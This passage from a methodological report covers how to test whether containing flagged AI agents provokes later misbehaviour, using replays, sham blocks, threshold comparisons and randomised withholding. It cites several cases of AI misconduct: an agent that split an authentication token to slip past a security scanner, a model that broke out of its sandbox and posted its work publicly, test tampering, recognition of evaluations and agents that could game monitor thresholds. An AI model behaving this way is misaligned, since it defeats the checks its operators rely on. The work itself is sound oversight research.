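| Maybe damaging | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

The mark appears only after an edit is finished, so it cannot have changed the edit. The jump comes from reviewers treating the same kind of edit differently. At the highest threshold, bots on some editions also revert edits automatically, which makes that result less reliable. At the lowest threshold, the mark roughly tripled the rate, a far larger gap than the one between 9% and 6%.

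The extra reverts don't seem to have been mostly mistakes. For edits by unregistered users at the middle threshold, a third editor later overturned 2.81% of reverts when the mark was present and 3.08% when it was not. The marks probably led reviewers to damage they would otherwise have missed. They also raised the revert rate more where reviewers were less suspicious. At the lowest threshold, the rate rose from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered users and from 13.5% to 19.2% for unregistered ones. A single correction for closer scrutiny would therefore be wrong for many kinds of case.

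The estimates apply to edits near the thresholds and to volunteers reviewing other people's work, so they don't predict the size of a detection effect for AI agents. In a withholding trial, the monitor has flagged every episode in both groups, so the risk is that reviewers see something extra in the contained group, such as a block or an open investigation.

### Recording and grading both groups alike

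The operator can remove much of this difference by using the same logging software in both groups and running it where the agent cannot alter it. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed the importance of independent logs in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They gave agents from 15 models a routine data task in a folder with a planted file. The file had the same name as a standard Python component, so it could run hidden code when the agent's program loaded it. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files.

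The hidden code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent's final report didn't mention the security problem, and in 10 the agent deleted or overwrote the trace the code had left. A reviewer relying on the reports would have learned of at most 13 cases. The hidden code was an attack on the agents, not misbehaviour by them, but reports can omit misbehaviour too. If an operator switches on a monitor that catches what reports omit only after containing an agent, the detection gap could be much wider than 90% against 60%.

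Whoever grades the logs, whether a person or an AI, should not know which group an episode belongs to. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models that graded agents' work and could run code or query databases to check it. Adding one false sentence, which said that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a model had previously got right. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. A grader who learns that a security system stopped an agent may therefore be too ready to find fault with what the agent did next.

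Removing such information is safer than telling the grader to ignore it, because a warning helps but not reliably. For one model in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning cut overturned verdicts from 18% to 5%. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 check messaging campaigns against content rules, with an earlier wrong label left in the data. The model switched to the wrong label in 10.2% of the cases it had judged correctly when the label was absent. A warning reduced this to 4.3% but did not help on a separate scoring task.

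Medical trials suggest a more modest bias among people. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcomes. Unblinded assessors made treatments look better, with odds ratios about 14% lower on average. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a much larger exaggeration, about 36%, in a study of outcomes that required judgement, but almost none when those outcomes were pooled with objective ones such as deaths. An operator can therefore make the result depend less on blinding by choosing outcomes that can be checked in a log. For example, it is easier to grade fairly whether an agent deleted a file outside its project than whether it acted deceptively.

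Blinding graders is difficult because the transcript may reveal the group. The operator can delete the denial message and show graders only the user's request and the later actions, but the agent may write that it is changing its approach because a command was blocked. Surgical trials have a similar problem because, as *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes, the treatment is often impossible to conceal. To check the blinding, the operator can ask graders to guess each episode's group. If they do better than chance, the objective outcomes deserve more weight.

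Even blind graders cannot find misbehaviour that the monitor missed if they read only the passages it flagged. The operator should also send them a random sample of unflagged passages from both groups. In a different field, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of 650 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled. Cases the model had missed accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, with a plausible range of 57% to 99%.

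The audit can also be used to correct the results. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) describes a method that survey statisticians have used for decades. Reviewers carefully grade a random sample of episodes from each group, whether flagged or not. For each group, the analyst subtracts the original grades from the careful ones, averages the differences, and adds that average to the group's original rate. In the 9% and 6% example, the careful grades would on average be 1 percentage point higher in the contained group and 4 points higher in the withheld group, so both corrected rates would be 10%.

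The analyst has to make this correction separately for each group. Pooling the two samples would add the same 2.5 points to both rates, giving 11.5% and 8.5%, and leave the false difference of 3 points. Mozer proves that this bias equals the difference in average grading error between the groups, so increasing the number of careful grades doesn't reduce it.

A shared correction can even widen the false difference between the groups. If the analyst applied the epidemiologists' formula with a detection probability of 75% for both groups, the recorded 10.8% and 7.8% would become 12.1% and 7.9%, widening the difference from 3 percentage points to about 4. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this amplification becomes severe when the grader is weak.

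### Varying containment and watching separately

Containment often combines a restriction with closer watching. The same combination arose in trials of probation, where closer supervision raised recorded violations. To separate the effects of the restriction and the watching, an operator can use a two-by-two design, randomly assigning each flagged episode to have the restriction or not and to receive ordinary or closer watching. The table compares the recorded rates that would result if the restriction had no effect on behaviour with those that would result if it raised misbehaviour from 10% to 15%.

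| | Ordinary watching (finds 60%) | Closer watching (finds 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction, 10% misbehave | 6% | 9% |
| Restriction with no effect, 10% misbehave | 6% | 9% |
| Restriction that provokes, 15% misbehave | 9% | 13.5% |

If an operator always combines the restriction with closer watching, and the restriction has no effect, the recorded rates would be 6% in the withheld group and 9% in the contained group. The contained group's rate would also be 9% if the restriction provoked misbehaviour and the watching stayed ordinary. With all four combinations of restriction and watching, the operator can compare restricted and unrestricted agents under the same watching, so any difference is due to the restriction. A ratio is more informative than a difference here because the provoking restriction adds 3 points under ordinary watching and 4.5 under closer watching, but multiplies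 the recorded rate by 1.5 in both.

Closer watching may also change an agent's behaviour if the agent can tell it is being watched. The recorded rates would then reflect changes in both behaviour and detection. The operator can separate the two by keeping full logs in all four conditions and having blind graders examine every log with equal care afterwards. Any remaining difference between ordinary and closer watching should then be a difference in behaviour.

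### Episodes that stop early

A stopped agent cannot misbehave. If containment halts some episodes, the contained group's rate will fall even if the agents that continue become worse.

For example, an operator assigns 1,000 flagged episodes to containment and withholds it from another 1,000. The software halts 400 of the contained episodes, and agents misbehave in 90 of the remaining 600. In the withheld group, agents misbehave in 100 episodes. Across all assigned episodes, containment reduces misbehaviour from 10% to 9%. Among only the contained episodes that continue, the misbehaviour rate is 15%, which suggests that containment provoked the agents it left running.

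That second comparison isn't fair either, because the software didn't choose the 400 at random. Perhaps none of the agents it halted would have misbehaved without containment. The roughly 100 contained episodes that would have gone wrong without it would then all be among the 600, a rate of 16.7%, and the observed 15% would be a slight improvement. We can't tell from these numbers which account is right.

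The operator should therefore keep every episode in its assigned group and report the number of halts alongside the rate of misbehaviour. Comparing the groups over all assigned episodes shows the effect of the containment policy as a whole. To find out whether a block provokes an agent, the operator needs a form of containment that leaves the agent running, and should test halting as a separate condition.

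Yang and colleagues studied agents with a method that medical statisticians use when patients leave a study early. For each step, the method calculates what share of the episodes still running without an incident get through that step without one. Multiplying these shares together gives the probability of having had no incident so far. Episodes that end without an incident drop out of the calculation after their last step. By step 5, an estimated 71% of episodes with one kind of planted file had avoided running the hidden code, compared with 38% for another kind.

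This works if the reason an episode ended is unrelated to what the agent would have done next. It fails for a rule like Claude Code's limit on consecutive denials, because that rule removes the most persistent agents.

### Choosing what to count

Episodes also differ in length without any halt. Imagine 100 episodes per group, in which each withheld agent takes 20 more actions after the flag and each contained agent takes 30. Every action has the same 1% chance of being an attempt at misbehaviour. An operator could summarise the result in three ways:

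- A fixed number of later actions. Over the first 20 actions, the operator would expect 20 attempts in each group. This gives both groups the same opportunity, but it hides the ten expected attempts that occur because containment lengthened the episodes.
- A rate per action. Both groups have a rate of 1%. This also hides the extra length, and harmless actions can dilute it. If a contained agent reads twenty files before trying the same deletion again, its rate falls although it has done nothing better.
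- A count of attempts. The totals are 30 and 20, so this includes the effect of length. However, it hides how the attempts are distributed. One agent that retries the same command 30 times produces the same total as 30 agents that each try once.

These measures can differ widely. In Yang and colleagues' trials, the hidden code ran more than once in 45 of the 62 affected trials, and 19 times in one of them. A reasonable main outcome is the share of episodes with at least one attempt within a fixed number of actions, because a few persistent agents cannot dominate it. The operator can then use the total number of attempts, the number of distinct actions attempted and the length of each episode to check whether retries or longer episodes explain a difference. The operator should choose the main outcome before seeing the data.

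Whatever the measure, it has to cover the same period in both groups. Yang and colleagues recorded whether agents looked for traces of the hidden code, but only until the code first ran. If it never ran, they checked the whole trial. They acknowledge that this gave agents in those trials more opportunity to look, which may explain part of the association between looking for traces and safety.

### Attempted and completed violations

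Counting only completed violations makes containment look almost perfect. Comparing blocked attempts in the contained group with completed violations in the uncontained group can make it look much worse than it is.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports both attempted and completed violations, but under different conditions. Two older models were given a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a payment to avoid the limit. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers and the other let them go through. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of scenarios with the blocking bank and completed one in 41% with the permissive bank.

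The 41% is a rate of completed violations, so we cannot conclude from it that blocking doubled the attempts. A fair comparison needs attempts counted under both versions. Yu and colleagues also describe a model that, when asked to move $2,000, split it into two transfers of $1,000. It did this with the permissive bank, where nothing had blocked it. In a log that covered only contained episodes, the split would have looked like a reaction to a denial.

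An operator needs to measure both attempted and completed violations in each group. The monitor therefore has to keep recording verdicts on later actions in episodes where containment was withheld, even when no response follows. For example, containment might raise the share of episodes with a later attempt from 10% to 15% but cut the share with a completed violation from 9% to 1%. It would then be provoking misbehaviour while preventing harm, and a single combined figure would hide one of these effects.

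Actions that break a rule only because the agent is contained, such as the routine commands that followed Munirathinam's halt notice, need their own category. Graders can identify them by asking whether the same action would have broken a rule without containment. For example, if an agent loses network access and then tries to download an ordinary software package, the attempt belongs in this category because the download would otherwise have been allowed.

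An action can count as misbehaviour even when only a contained agent has a reason to take it. An agent that edits its own list of permissions to regain access has broken a rule that applies to both groups, so the edit counts as misbehaviour in the main comparison. Excluding it because withheld agents had no need to do it would remove the kind of reaction to containment that the trial is meant to detect.

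## Comparisons that do not leave a suspected agent free

An operator can learn a good deal about containment before letting any flagged agent proceed. The operator can rerun flagged episodes in an isolated copy of their environment and substitute harmless actions for dangerous ones. Existing practice also produces comparisons by accident, such as when an agent scores just below the threshold or a reviewer responds slowly. None of these comparisons measures quite the same effect as a live trial, but they are much less risky, so it makes sense to try them first.

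### Replaying a flagged episode

Replay restarts an episode from a saved point. A case from OpenAI shows why this would be useful. An agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because the agent's code contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The agent then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them while running, so that the complete token never appeared in the code. It's impossible to tell from the log whether the agent would have gone on to break other rules if the first attempt had succeeded.

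To find out by replay, the operator would take these steps:

1. Save the conversation, files and tool settings at the moment after the agent issues the flagged command and before any result comes back.
2. Start 200 copies of the agent from that state in an isolated environment.
3. Return the denial to 100 copies, and a realistic result of a successful command to the other 100.
4. Let every copy continue for the same number of actions, and have blind graders count attempts at misbehaviour.

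The saved point has to come after the flagged command because a language model's actions are partly random. If the copies started earlier, many would never issue the command.

Suppose 40 of the contained copies and 15 of the others misbehave. The estimated effect of containment on this one episode is 25 percentage points, give or take about 12. Medical trials can't estimate the effect on one patient this way, because a doctor can't return the patient to the moment before treatment and try the alternative. They compare different patients and report an average instead. Replay samples both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), from the same starting point. Each copy makes its own random choices, so replay can't show both outcomes of a single run, but it can estimate the probability of misbehaviour with and without containment. With enough saved episodes, the operator could also see whether containment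 provokes some agents and deters others.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that restarts a run from a chosen step, changes one thing and runs forward many times. It can replace a tool's result, which is how an agent normally receives a denial. It can also change nothing and let the agent choose again, which matters because outcomes vary even without an intervention. Commercial models can respond differently to identical input even at their least random setting, partly because of how providers group requests for processing. Shah checked the method on artificial processes with known causes and demonstrated it with imitation tools.

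The null change also shows why the operator has to rerun both groups instead of comparing contained replays with the original log. Suppose agents misbehave in 30% of runs from a given state, and the operator selects only episodes in which they misbehaved. The misbehaviour rate in the original log is 100% because of that selection, and it would be 30% in replays with nothing changed. If the replays had included containment, the operator might attribute the whole drop to containment.

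After pausing internal use of the model that evaded the scanner, OpenAI added new safeguards and reran a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI cautions that the model would not necessarily pursue the same misaligned action in every rerun, because of randomness and because the environment could not be rebuilt perfectly. It describes no reruns without the new safeguards. That was reasonable for testing whether a monitor catches misbehaviour, but it doesn't show whether the monitor's interventions changed what the agent did next.

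An operator with few flagged episodes should avoid creating more by writing forbidden commands into an agent's history, because a model may respond differently to text it didn't produce. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models deciding whether to blackmail somebody in a fictional scenario, and inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from another context generally had little effect on the decision. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled repeatedly until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. An operator can still insert a denial, because agents normally receive denials from outside, but the command before it should be one the agent chose.

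### Building a convincing copy

A replay test is only as reliable as its copy of the agent's environment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI explain that operators often can't rebuild every server and account an agent used, but connecting the agent to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to avoid. For coding agents, they had a second language model write the results of the agent's commands. They used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

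In a test of the simulation, another model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A containment replay is harder to simulate because the log covers only one of the two branches. If the software blocked the original command, the log contains the denial and the agent's reaction, but not what the command would have returned. The simulating model therefore has to generate more without a record for the copies that are allowed to proceed. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when a new run takes a very different path, and that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment. A poor simulation could therefore provoke misbehaviour in the uncontained copies and hide a real effect of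 containment.

The operator can check the contained half of the replay against live use, because the contained copies should misbehave about as often as contained agents do there. Williams and colleagues made a similar check on ChatGPT conversations. Their worst error in forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour concerned a form of cheating in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. By replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, they found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real environment. The operator cannot check the uncontained copies this way, because there are no live episodes to compare them with.

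An agent may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Without being prompted, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.84% and 76% of the conventional evaluations. Replays of real use therefore seem much harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, at least in chat.

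If agents recognise the test equally often in both groups, the measured effect will probably shrink. Unequal recognition is worse because it can create an effect where none exists. An agent might well be more suspicious when a dangerous command appears to succeed than when it is routinely denied. Suppose 10% of agents would misbehave in either group, but a fifth of the uncontained copies recognise the test and behave perfectly. The uncontained group's misbehaviour rate falls to 8%, so containment appears to raise misbehaviour by 2 percentage points.

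A sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access, can also fail. The same OpenAI model once spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its work on a public website. Simulated tools reduce this danger because the agent's commands never reach a real system.

Even a convincing replay covers only the episode it restarts. It can't show whether an agent writes something in its notes that changes its next session, or what a real user would have done after seeing the flagged action. Rare misbehaviour is also hard to study. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

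### Sham interventions

A sham block tests the effect of a denial on agents that nobody suspects. The operator's software randomly selects a small share of harmless actions in unflagged episodes and returns the usual denial. Equally harmless actions in the comparison group go ahead. The operator then counts later misbehaviour in both groups. Real containment still applies to anything the monitor flags.

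The main drawback is interrupted work, and agents already encounter similar interruptions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include some kind of denial. But auto mode's mistaken blocks can't replace a random sham, because the harmless actions a classifier blocks tend to be the ones that look dangerous.

If sham-blocked agents misbehave more than the others, an unexpected obstacle is enough to provoke misbehaviour. If they don't, this explanation becomes less likely, but containment could still provoke an agent that was already trying to get around a rule.

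Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Knowing When to Intervene*, although their interventions were not blocks. In one part, Qwen3.5 Flash worked on programming problems, some of which had contradictory tests that no honest solution could pass. After each of the first five failed submissions, the software randomly sent the agent either a neutral note or a hostile message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The researchers measured whether their software detected a violation by the end of the run.

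| When the hostile message arrived | Increase in detected violations (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| With fewer than half the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| With at least 80% passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The message had its largest estimated effects when the agent was nearly out of attempts or close to finishing. The intervals are wide, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Still, an operator who places sham blocks only at the start of episodes could miss an effect that appears later, so sham blocks should occur at similar times to real flags.

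Randomising several times within one run yields more data, but an early block can change which actions the agent attempts later, and therefore where later blocks can fall. The operator has to decide whether to measure the effect of one block when later blocks continue at random, or the effect of one block followed by none. The known probability of a block is enough to estimate the first effect without bias. Estimating the second requires further assumptions about how the effect varies between situations, because few runs will happen to have no later blocks. Sawarni and colleagues treated whole runs as the independent units when calculating their intervals, since decisions within a run affect one another.

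Researchers can also fake the dangerous action. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, approving the dangerous command ran nothing dangerous, because only the text of the request had changed. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that a single test at the start would have missed.

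The subjects were people, but an operator could adapt the method to agents by changing what the agents read and ensuring that the dangerous action has no effect. For example, after a real or sham block, the operator could leave a password that opens nothing where the agent can reach it and record whether the agent tries it.

A more ambitious version for flagged agents would stop every flagged command but randomly tell some agents that the command had succeeded. Neither group could do the flagged damage, so a difference in later behaviour would come from what the agents were told. The deception could fail quickly if an agent found a file it had supposedly deleted. The false message could also mislead the user, who would have to learn the truth before relying on the agent's report.

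### Comparing scores on either side of a threshold

If a monitor triggers containment at a score of 80, the operator can compare episodes that scored 79 with episodes that scored 81. The policy already lets the lower-scoring episodes proceed, so the comparison releases no additional agents. It assumes that episodes just below and just above the threshold are alike apart from containment, which is plausible if small differences in score are mostly noise. The monitor must also produce a numerical score, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which episodes were close to the threshold.

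Wikipedia's threshold for marking suspicious edits made it possible to detect changes in reviewers. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used the same approach on Facebook to test whether moderation changes the people being moderated. A randomised trial would have left harmful comments in place, and malicious users might have exploited it, so the study instead analysed 412 million comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold, so readers had to change a setting to see them. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the person who had posted it.

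Scores did not completely determine whether a comment was deleted. Users could report a low-scoring comment, and other systems could protect a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. If this probability rises from 20% to 70% and later violations fall by 0.06 per user, deletion prevents an estimated 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12 violations per user. This estimate applies only to comments whose treatment depended on which side of the threshold they fell.

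The real estimate for people with no recent violations was very similar. In the week after a deletion, Facebook hid or deleted 0.117 fewer of their comments on average (95% interval 0.084 to 0.151). Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so deletion roughly halved the rate. People who had a comment deleted also posted about 4.6 fewer comments that week, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold, which could explain part of the fall in violations. By four weeks, the reduction in posting was no longer detectable, but the reduction in violations was still 0.192. Deletion also reduced violations among people with an earlier offence, although those estimates were less precise.

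Hiding a comment had no clear effect on later violations. Over the first week, the estimated effect on first-time offenders ranged from 0.011 fewer violations to 0.026 more. Facebook normally hid comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment alone.

In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also prevented an estimated 0.88 later violations by participants other than the original author. Agents that share files or messages could influence one another in a similar way, in which case comparing individual episodes would miss part of the effect.

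Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the main assumption by looking for a jump in behaviour before the moderated comment, when moderation could not yet have caused one. They found no statistically significant jump and no sign that users were adjusting their comments to stay below the threshold. Agents may be better at avoiding detection, since the agent that split its token had changed its code specifically to get past a scanner. If determined agents learn to keep their scores at 79, the episodes on either side of 80 are no longer alike.

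The estimate also applies only near the cutoff. A block might make little difference to an ambiguous action that scores 81 and a large difference to an obvious attack that scores 99, but the comparison does not measure the effect at 99. It also uses only a small part of the data. In the Facebook study, about 162,000 of the 1.3 million users contributed to the one-week estimate for first-time offenders.

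### Using chance delays

When a person has to review a flag before containment begins, the flagged agent stays uncontained during the review. The operator can compare its behaviour in that period with its behaviour under containment, as long as the comparison accounts for changes that would have happened anyway.

Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues developed this method in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), which studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Human moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018, about 40% of them more than two hours after they were posted. The researchers wanted to know whether people broke fewer rules after a removal, but considered it wrong to randomize which comments the moderators removed.

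A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Across 2,752 comment removals, the commenter's rate of violations rose before the removal and fell afterwards. The removal might have caused the fall, or the commenter might have been angriest when writing the offending comment and then calmed down.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers matched each author with another whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer. Suppose moderators removed one person's comment after three hours and the other's after four. At the three-hour mark, only the first person had experienced a removal. The researchers compared each person's last comment before that mark with their first comment after it:

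effect = (after − before, for the person whose comment was removed) − (after − before, for the person still waiting)

In an invented example, if violations fall from 12% to 6% in the first group and from 12% to 11% in the second, the estimated effect of removal is a fall of 5 percentage points. In the study, removal significantly reduced violations among 1,139 matched pairs who kept commenting in the same discussion, and among 775 pairs who commented elsewhere on the forum. The matched group proved essential, because in an early version without it the researchers had found an eventual increase in violations.

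The method is valid only if the length of the delay is unrelated to how the person would have behaved. Moderators might violate this condition by handling the worst comments first, and security staff would probably do the same with flagged agents. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced the risk by matching people with similar delays, and they confirmed that the two groups had similar violation rates before the removal. An operator could do better by using delays whose cause is unrelated to the agent's behaviour, such as a backlog of other cases.

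Comparisons based on chance delays can't measure the effect of an automatic block, because the block arrives before the flagged action runs. They suit responses that people start later, such as restricting an account or pausing a long session. They also cover only agents that act both before and after the response. In the ChangeMyView study, the researchers could compare only one comment before the removal with one after it, and people who left the forum dropped out of the analysis. The researchers describe the study as exploratory because they did not fix their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

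In both moderation studies, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, and neither found that moderation provoked people. This is some evidence against the idea that containment generally backfires, but it may not carry over to AI agents. People remember warnings and have reason to fear the next penalty: ChangeMyView usually banned users after a third removal, and Facebook suspended repeat offenders for a day. An agent that remembers nothing from earlier sessions has no such history to deter it.

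## Withholding containment at random in live use

Before running a live trial, an operator needs to know how often the monitor flags an episode and how many of those flags are wrong. The operator can learn both from log-only monitoring, or shadow mode, in which the monitor checks real work and records its verdicts but the software does not act on them.

Suppose agents run 2,000 episodes a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, or 600 in 30 days. Reviewers grade a random 100 of those and find that 70 were harmless, so about 420 of the 600 are probably false alarms. The operator now knows roughly how many episodes a month-long trial could include, and that most of them would involve agents that had done nothing wrong. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a protocol for testing an app for people with chronic pain, describes a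 similar way of planning a trial. The study begins with a four-week trial, partly to learn how often the app's conditions for offering help arise, which will guide the probabilities used in a later 12-week trial.

Log-only monitoring also measures how often agents misbehave after a flag if nobody responds, which is the average of Y(0) for flagged episodes. It can't measure the effect of containment, because that also requires the average of Y(1), and the operator has not contained any of these episodes.

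### Two deployments that began by only logging

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's applications and more than 12,000 developers reach language models. The controls it discusses mostly limit which models people may use and how much they may spend, rather than monitor for misbehaviour, but PayPal introduces them much as an operator might introduce containment. The gateway always tracks usage, and a separate switch determines whether it enforces a limit. New controls start in shadow mode on real traffic, so a faulty rule can't cut off AI tools for the whole company. Administrators can also test a draft budget against spending already recorded in the current period.

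During shadow mode, users can see how close they are to a limit, and coding agents display the figure in a status line. A developer who sees 95% may switch to a cheaper model, although nothing would have stopped them from continuing. That is useful for controlling budgets, but it would spoil a study of containment because the log would no longer record what people do without the control. An operator who wants a baseline for containment has to hide the verdicts from both agents and users.

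*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports a smaller deployment with stricter rules. Wu, an independent researcher, built an observer that reads what an AI agent system delivers to its user and looks for errors the system has turned into convincing false content. In one earlier incident, the system turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". When enforcement is on, the observer's verdicts lower a quality score and alert a person, but they don't restrict the agents.

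On its first live run, the observer wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. Wu fixed the fault the same day. The observer then flagged nothing during a 26-day shadow period. Before reading the data, Wu had set three conditions for turning on enforcement: no recurring false alarm left unfixed, either a confirmed catch or a period without flags, and almost no running cost on quiet days. All three were met. Enforcement was then on for 12 days with usable data, and the observer again flagged nothing. Wu therefore reports its precision, the share of flags that are correct, as undefined rather than 100%, because there were no flags to assess.

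The system may have made no such errors during those 38 days without a flag, or the observer may have missed them. In offline tests, the observer caught all six examples of known failures and none of the four examples of new kinds. Log-only monitoring can measure false alarms only if the monitor raises some, and it can't reveal missed cases unless reviewers also check episodes the monitor did not flag.

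### Why a log-only period is a poor control group

An operator might log for a month, turn on containment for the next, and compare the rates of later misbehaviour. The weakness, as with any before-and-after comparison, is that the agents and their work may change between the two months.

For example, suppose misbehaviour follows 12% of flags in the log-only month and 18% in the month with containment. Containment appears to have added 6 percentage points. But a new version of the agent also arrived between the months, and without containment it would have misbehaved after 20% of flags. Containment therefore reduced misbehaviour by 2 percentage points, although the comparison suggests an increase.

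Wu's deployment had a similar problem. During the enforcing period, code audits found several hidden faults before they could affect anything the user saw. If the observer had raised fewer flags in the enforcing period than in the shadow period, the audits could have explained the drop. Wu lists this as an unresolved confound.

Random assignment solves this because both groups are observed over the same weeks. It can also be easier to organise than switching a response off. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, consider hospitals that phone recently discharged patients to prevent readmissions. Pausing the calls for a month would leave the callers without work, but a trial can keep the number of calls the same and assign them at random. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, ran such a trial with 1,518 patients.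 The university's ethics board treated the trial as quality improvement, because it randomised a service the hospital already provided, and waived the need for consent.

### Fraudulent payments and clinical holdout sets

Payment companies faced this problem when they began blocking suspicious card payments automatically. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, tells customers in its guide *Testing Stripe Radar* that they cannot know which blocked charges would have been fraudulent. This is because cardholders have nothing to dispute when a payment is blocked.

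In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how Stripe dealt with this. In the simplest version, Stripe blocks payments that the model scores above 50, except for a random 5% that it lets through. It then waits to see which of those payments cardholders dispute, which can take weeks or months.

Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the software lets 5,000 of them through. If 4,000 of those prove fraudulent, about 80% of the company's blocks are correct. Multiplying the 4,000 by 20 gives an estimated 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through as usual, so the model identifies about 89% of all fraud.

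Stripe released payments at random to measure its model's accuracy and collect unbiased data for training the next one. The same method could help test whether a block provokes more fraud, which Stripe was not studying. The company would compare what people tried after a blocked payment with what they tried after a released one. Manapat says a fraudster may try a declined card ten times in a row, which resembles a blocked agent repeating its command.

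Medical statisticians reached a similar idea while studying how to update risk scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions and correctly treats a certain drug as a risk. Doctors who see the score take patients off the drug, so fewer of them need emergency care. A new model fitted to the later records then underestimates the drug's danger. Among other remedies, the paper suggests a holdout set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, so that it can't influence their care. If the hospital chose this group at random, it would have something close to a clinical trial of the score, but the patients in the group would lose any benefit the score brings.

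Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues developed this into a full method in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022). Their example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk and distorts the records later used to update the score. Women in the holdout set would receive the best care available without a score.

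Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues insist that the holdout set "must be actively generated". A hospital can't use the women who had a score but received no aspirin as its holdout set, since most of them went untreated because their scores were low. For the same reason, actions that scored below a monitor's threshold can't substitute for flagged episodes randomly selected to go without containment.

A hospital has to avoid calculating the score, or at least keep it from doctors, because a doctor who sees it may act on it. An AI operator can instead score every episode, keep the results secret, and compare contained episodes with similarly scored ones in which containment was withheld.

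### The procedure

For each flag, the operator's software would take these steps:

1. Score the action or episode and record the monitor's verdict as usual.
2. Check whether the flag belongs to a category too severe to leave uncontained. If so, contain it and leave it out of the trial.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the chosen probability of withholding, assign the episode to the withheld group. Otherwise, assign it to the contained group.
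4. Record the score, the probability, the number drawn, the usual response and the response that actually followed.
5. In the withheld group, suppress the response before the agent, the user or any reviewer can see it.
6. Keep recording actions and verdicts in both groups, under the same rules.

The log might then contain entries like these, with a 10% probability of withholding:

| Score | Severe category | Probability of withholding | Number drawn | Usual response | Actual response |
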